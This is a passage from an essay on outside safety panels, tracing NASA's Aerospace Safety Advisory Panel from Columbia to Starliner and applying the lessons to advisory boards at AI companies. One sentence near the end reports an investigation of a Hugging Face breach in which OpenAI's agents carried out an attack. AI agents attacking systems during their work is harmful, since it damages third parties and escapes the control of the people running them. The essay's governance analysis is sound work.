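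Less than ten months later, on 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Blomberg had warned about budgets and maintenance, which is not the same as predicting the accident. His testimony gave NASA no particular reason to stop a flight. It would have been easier to act on if he had named the most important upgrades and said when NASA should stop flying without them.

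The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam strike, and it criticised the safety panel for having too little influence. The panel did have little influence, but the criticism was somewhat harsh because its members had no power to make NASA act or spend more. All nine panel members resigned in September 2003.

NASA had to appoint new members because the law still required a panel, whereas Axon could design a more limited council after nine of its advisers resigned. NASA gave the new members a new charter and asked for quarterly reports. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report annually to lawmakers as well as the administrator, and to check whether NASA was following the accident investigators' recommendations. It also added safety management and culture to the panel's subjects. Congress was also adapting the panel to the last accident, but it added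 to a broad remit, so the panel could still examine new spacecraft.

#### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, on its first flight with a crew. NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days. Starliner's propulsion system had problems, so the astronauts stayed about nine months and came home on a different spacecraft.

In December 2025, the panel criticised the way NASA had classified the flight. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports the panel's finding that NASA's own workforce had been unsure how serious the problems were. In February 2026, 20 months after the launch, NASA declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026).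 In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), the new administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the panel would brief Congress within a week.

The panel's 2025 annual report, released on 25 February 2026, recommended that NASA declare mishaps and prominent close calls promptly. A late declaration can delay a formal investigation and leave engineers unsure how cautious to be. The panel may have helped to change NASA's position on Starliner, but its influence is as hard to measure as that of OpenAI's advisers. A separate team had also investigated the flight, and Isaacman was already trying to make the agency more open. He said of the annual report that NASA was "already on the path to implementing change".

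The other two recommendations were that NASA reconsider the goals and design of Artemis III, a planned Moon mission that the panel considered high-risk, and change how it buys spacecraft and services for human spaceflight. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts were reducing NASA's staff to the smallest number since 1960, and that contracts for commercial services made it less clear who was responsible for safety. These warnings resemble Blomberg's in 2002, but the panel now ties some of them to a named mission, which makes them easier to act on.

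Even this panel's public record has gaps. NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* lists minutes from four meetings in 2022 and four in 2023. The newest minutes date from February 2024, although the page also has a notice for a meeting in May 2026. The panel may have published later minutes elsewhere. Without them, it would be hard to tell when the panel first raised a concern and how long NASA took to respond.

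### Choosing a remit after an accident

AI companies are likely to make BP's mistake, because directors, journalists and employees are asking about the most recent incident. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach examined one attack by OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI based a permanent advisory board on that investigation alone, its members might spend years on cyber tests while the next serious failure came from a model that gave someone dangerous biological advice.

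Reviewers could start with the accident and have the right to follow its causes into other parts of the company. For example, if they found that management had hidden a weak result in an average, they could check whether it had done the same in other divisions, without having to inspect the whole company. The directors could also ask the reviewers once a year which serious hazards had no independent review, and publish the answer with their own response.

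Two cases can't show how often outside panels work. BP and NASA are well known because of their disasters, and a panel that prevented an explosion might leave little evidence that one had been coming. Congress also funds NASA, while no legislature controls an AI company's budget, so a public report to lawmakers would probably affect an AI company less unless they were willing to pass a law. The case for a broader remit is stronger than these limits suggest, because it doesn't depend on the panels having prevented anything. If BP's monitor never looked at drilling, he could not have warned the directors about it.
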